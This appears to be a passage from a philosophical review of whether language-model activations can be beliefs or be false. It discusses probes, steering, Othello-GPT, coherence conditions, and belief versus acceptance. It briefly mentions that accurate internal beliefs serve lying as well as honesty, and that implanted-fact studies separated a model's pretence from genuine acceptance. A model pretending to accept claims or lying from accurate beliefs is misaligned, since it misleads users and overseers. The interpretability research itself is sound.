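An activation's purpose is harder to identify in a model trained to predict human text. One speaker in the dialogue suggests that when such a model writes "the earth is flat", it may be predicting the next words well, and so not misrepresenting anything by its own standards.

Part of a model can have a narrower function than the whole model. An activation could have the function of representing where the Eiffel Tower is, because representing the location helped the model predict text. The activation could then be false even when the model predicts the next word well.

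This reply is less convincing for a mistake repeated throughout the training text. If nearly every text gave the wrong birthplace for a minor composer, the activation most useful in training would match the texts. We could call it false about the composer or correct about what people write, and its usefulness in training would be no reason to prefer either description. Othello-GPT doesn't have this problem, because the legality of a move depends on the real board.

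Post-training might settle some of these cases by rewarding true answers. But its objective differs from that of pretraining, and Harding notes that this complicates any claim about what training selected a state to do. The argument that activations can be false is therefore stronger for Othello boards and well-documented facts than for common misconceptions.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein want conditions that fit philosophical accounts of belief and that researchers can test. They propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

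To meet the accuracy requirement, the state must be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. The requirement excludes disputed questions, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's training text. They rejected this because reasonableness is harder to test and does less to explain why models succeed.

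If the state is a credence, they measure its accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's actual credence. One such rule gives a penalty of $(1-x)^2$ for a credence of $x$ in a truth, and $x^2$ for the same credence in a falsehood. Someone who is 70 per cent confident can expect a penalty of

$$0.7(1-x)^2 + 0.3x^2,$$

which is lowest, at 0.21, when they report 0.7. If they claim to be certain, the expected penalty rises to 0.3. The proposition in question is true or false, but the credence of 0.7 is only more or less accurate. An activation that encodes a probability would have to be judged in the same way.

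Coherence requires credences to follow the rules of probability, at least approximately:

$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A),$$

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B).$$

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and 0.8 to "The Louvre is in Paris". It should then give 0.1 to "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris". Its score for "Both are in Paris" must be at most 0.8, because "both" can't be more probable than either statement alone, and at least 0.7, because otherwise "At least one is in Paris" would have a probability above 1. If the score for "both" is 0.75, the score for "at least one" must be 0.95. A probe that gave 0.3 to the negated statement or 0.5 to "both" would be incoherent.

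The condition also applies to rewordings, so "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score.

Testing combinations like these can show which end of a direction stands for truth, which comparing statements with their negations cannot do. Suppose we read the truth direction backwards by subtracting every score from 1. The Eiffel Tower statement now gets 0.1 and its negation 0.9, so they still add up to 1. But the Louvre statement gets 0.2 and "both" gets 0.25, which makes "both" more probable than either statement alone.

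Coherence still doesn't connect the scores to the real world. They could be perfectly coherent if they tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across topics. Truth directions partly meet this condition, since they carry over between simple facts but fail on statements that require more counting. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a rule that looked in later layers for more complex sentences, provided it worked for every topic. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. If a model tracked truth differently for each subject, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not find them all with one tool. A lack of uniformity is therefore a poor reason to deny that a particular state is true or false.

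The use test requires the model to rely on the state as a belief when deciding what to write. In one example, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then push its activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model uses that activation as a belief, it might recommend the newspaper instead. This would be better evidence than a changed true-or-false label, because the advice depends on what the sentence says. The test is harder to apply when we don't know what the model is trying to do, because accurate beliefs are as useful for lying as for being honest.

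Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant for their purposes, because anything that marks sentences as true could also mark a false sentence as true. They are right that the mark can be wrong. But a system of marks could meet their four conditions even if the propositions were represented elsewhere, so the conditions do not show that a proposition and its mark belong to the same state.

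Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open whether a belief has to be stable over time. People expect each other's beliefs to persist from day to day and to change in predictable ways when they learn something. But users mostly interact with a model whose weights no longer change, so Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to treat changes during training as a reason to deny that the model has beliefs. On this view, the drift that Mácha describes would not disqualify a state from being a belief.

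### Testing the four conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions to language models that generate text one token at a time. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models distinguished true from false statements well, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training probes on diverse data produced directions consistent across domains.

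Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence, which they measured by testing probes across datasets and by calibrating them. Calibration adjusts a probe's scores so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements scored 0.8 are true. This makes the scores usable as probabilities but does not make them coherent, because a calibrated probe could still give 0.8 to both a sentence and its negation.

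The results were especially encouraging for individual heads. A head's output is only one contribution to the residual stream, so a good result for one head suggests a more specific location for the representation than a good result for the whole stream. But Wang and Veitch could often make a model's answers as truthful by editing random heads as by editing heads with accurate probes, so random heads are an important comparison.

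A direction that is consistent across domains is also weaker evidence than it seems because, as Ying and colleagues pointed out, a probe trained on several kinds of truth might combine unrelated representations into one direction.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results fit some standard accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a mental state by its role in a system, so they can count a state as a belief even if it is unlike anything in a brain. The results support Mendozza and Søgaard's conclusion for a system that marks statements as true and acts on those marks.

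### Do activations have truth conditions?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that activations refer to things in the world and have truth conditions, meaning that they are true if the world is one way and false if it is another. They take conditions for representation from several theories. Depending on the theory, a representation has to carry information, influence behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet each condition.

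Part of the evidence for mirrored structure comes from an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They showed GPT-3 sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with names, all from a limited part of the colour spectrum, and asked it to name colours from a different part. According to Yetman, the correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time. The figure was 36 per cent when the researchers rotated the colour space, which changed every pair but preserved the relations between them, and 13 per cent when the pairs were random. GPT-3 had evidently learned how colours relate to one another, not just which name goes with which code.

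Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a study that bears more directly on propositions. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2-70b's activations at the last token of place names, at layer 50 of 80. The positions they decoded closely matched real geography. Such an activation has a subject, the named place, and represents its location. If the activation for the Eiffel Tower encoded the coordinates of Rome, and the model used them to answer questions about the tower, that single vector would be a good candidate for being false.

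The argument is weaker where its evidence comes from different systems. Othello-GPT provides good evidence for information and causal influence, but the colour results come from GPT-3's written output rather than its activations. A model could meet one condition with one state and another with a different state. Goldstein and Levinstein also leave open whether language models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to count as having beliefs and desires, so their claim about truth conditions is stronger than their claim about belief.

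An opposing view is that activations only carry information, and only sentences or whole agents can be true or false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* raises the question of whether a thermometer represents the temperature in itself or only for someone who reads it. If representation requires a reader, an activation might become true or false only once the model has turned it into a sentence. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a system can carry a lot of information about something without having any state whose role depends on that state's content.

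This view fits a probe direction that later layers ignore. It is less convincing for the Othello board, because the later layers produce moves that suit the position in the activations, which is much of what a reader would do. The activations therefore have a role that depends on their content and doesn't require a person to interpret them.

The claim that only whole agents can be right or wrong is more plausible for beliefs than for activations. The model trained on the inverse cube law could represent gravity falsely during one calculation without having a single clear belief about it.

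### Belief, acceptance and other people's beliefs

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) objects to listing the features of belief and then looking for an internal state that has them. The paper argues that a state could meet conditions like Herrmann and Levinstein's without being a belief. The state might instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating a proposition as good enough to act on whether or not one believes it.

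An engineer designing a bridge might assume that the steel is weaker than she believes it is, because a collapse would be catastrophic. For a garden shed, she drops the assumption. Her belief about the steel is the same in both cases, since it should change only with the evidence, but what she accepts depends on the stakes. A probe trained on true and false sentences cannot distinguish belief from acceptance.

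Friedman and Duede therefore want research to start from a model's behaviour in varied conversations. Researchers would change the prompts, the available tools, how much of the conversation the model receives, and its training or system instructions. Friedman and Duede borrow the argument from neuroscientists who warned that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation.

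In the research on implanted facts, raising the stakes helped distinguish pretence from the effects of document training. A truth probe on neutral sentences would not have revealed this difference.

Behaviour isn't enough either. In another of Yetman's examples, a driver called Maha takes a route she has never taken before to collect her children from school. Her arrival doesn't show whether she used a map, tried every possible road, or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn. To distinguish belief from acceptance, researchers could vary the stakes and the evidence separately while measuring and changing the relevant activations.

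The distinction matters more for whether the model has made a mistake than for whether the content is false. If an engineer plans on the steel being weak and it is strong, the proposition she accepts is false, but she has not made a mistake by planning on it.

A state may also represent someone else's belief rather than the model's own. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that some attention heads mainly encoded the belief of an all-knowing observer of a story, while others encoded the beliefs of both the observer and a character. The value slot that Steele and colleagues found is even less specific, because it can hold either the colour a character believes something to be or its actual colour in the story.

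*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a case in which one vector contains more of a proposition. When a story says that a character puts something in a container, the activation at the word for the contents includes labels for the character, the container and the contents. These labels record order, such as "first character", "second container" and "first drink". Like a sentence made of pronouns, the vector has structure but is true or false only together with the words its labels refer to. The full proposition is about what a character believes, and the model need not represent that belief as true.

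### More than one interpretation

The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* argues that Chalmers's thought log may have no unique correct version. For followers of Quine and Davidson, an attribution of beliefs and desires is correct if it makes the best sense of a system's behaviour and internal organisation. Several incompatible attributions might do this equally well.

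Suppose that a household robot fetches an umbrella for its owner whenever

$$p\,v > c,$$

where $p$ is its credence that it will rain, $v$ is the value it places on keeping the owner dry, and $c$ is the cost of fetching the umbrella. One interpreter sets $p$ to 0.8 and $v$ to 2.5. Another sets $p$ to 0.2 and $v$ to 10. Both products are 2, so the interpreters predict the same choices, but they disagree about whether the robot expects rain.

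Researchers can measure a model's credence and value separately if a new weather forecast changes one internal component and a more expensive coat changes another. It is harder to settle what a representation refers to. Suppose an interpreter takes the model's representation of the Eiffel Tower to refer to the tower's shadow, and takes "is in Paris" to mean "is the shadow of something in Paris". As long as the tower casts a shadow, this reading is true exactly when the tower is in Paris. If the interpreter reinterprets everything else to match, no evidence about when the representation is correct will rule this reading out.

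However, the shadow interpretation leaves every truth value unchanged. An activation that represents the tower as being in Rome is false on both interpretations. So an activation can have a definite truth value even when its content is indeterminate, and a log with several correct translations could still contain definite errors. The robot's credence is a harder case because whether the robot is wrong about the weather depends on which interpretation we choose.

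The abstract suggests either giving up this approach to interpretation or justifying stricter constraints on it. Function-based theories do not depend on an interpreter, but they can also fail to settle whether a state is true or false, as the example of the composer's birthplace shows.

### The experiments compared

The table applies five questions to the main experimental cases. "Not tested" means that the experiments described earlier did not address the question.

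| Case | Is the content structured? | Does the model use it? | Can it be false? | Is it the model's own attitude? | Does it survive further training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact edited in a middle layer | Perhaps only an association | Yes, in its answers | Only if it specifies a relation | Doubtful: edited models often mislabel the claim | Early methods fail after many more edits; newer ones last longer |
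| Othello board | Yes, square by square | Yes, to choose moves | Yes | Plausibly, in a very simple sense | Not tested |
| Who lives in which country | Yes, though researchers supply the relation | Yes, to answer questions | Yes, if it misrepresents the text | Not shown: it may only record the text | Mostly, after training to answer wrongly |
| What Anna believes | Yes, across several components | Yes, to answer questions | Not the colour alone | No, it is Anna's | Not tested |
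| Truth direction | No, it marks a sentence | Yes, to label statements | The mark can be wrong | Partly: it follows what the model has learned | Yes, for simple facts |
| Negated statements in OLMo 2 | Probably, after fine-tuning | Yes, after fine-tuning | Yes, if a false sentence counts as true | Not shown | Fine-tuning improved it |
| Fact implanted with documents | Not located in one state | Yes, even in distant tasks | Yes, as a belief of the whole model | Often, but less so for egregious facts | Not tested |

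The cases with the clearest structure provide weaker evidence of belief, because a model can connect Greg with Italy without accepting the story. Implanted facts provide better evidence that a model accepts a proposition, but the experiments did not identify an activation that contains it.

The Othello board does well on both tests because Othello-GPT uses it only to predict the next move. The model doesn't follow stories or track other players' beliefs, so we don't have to separate what it accepts from what it merely represents. A general language model does have to make that distinction, as with Anna's belief about the cup.

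An edited fact may be missing the relation, and the truth direction does not include the proposition. Later changes to the weights did the most damage to edited facts, mainly those edited with early methods.
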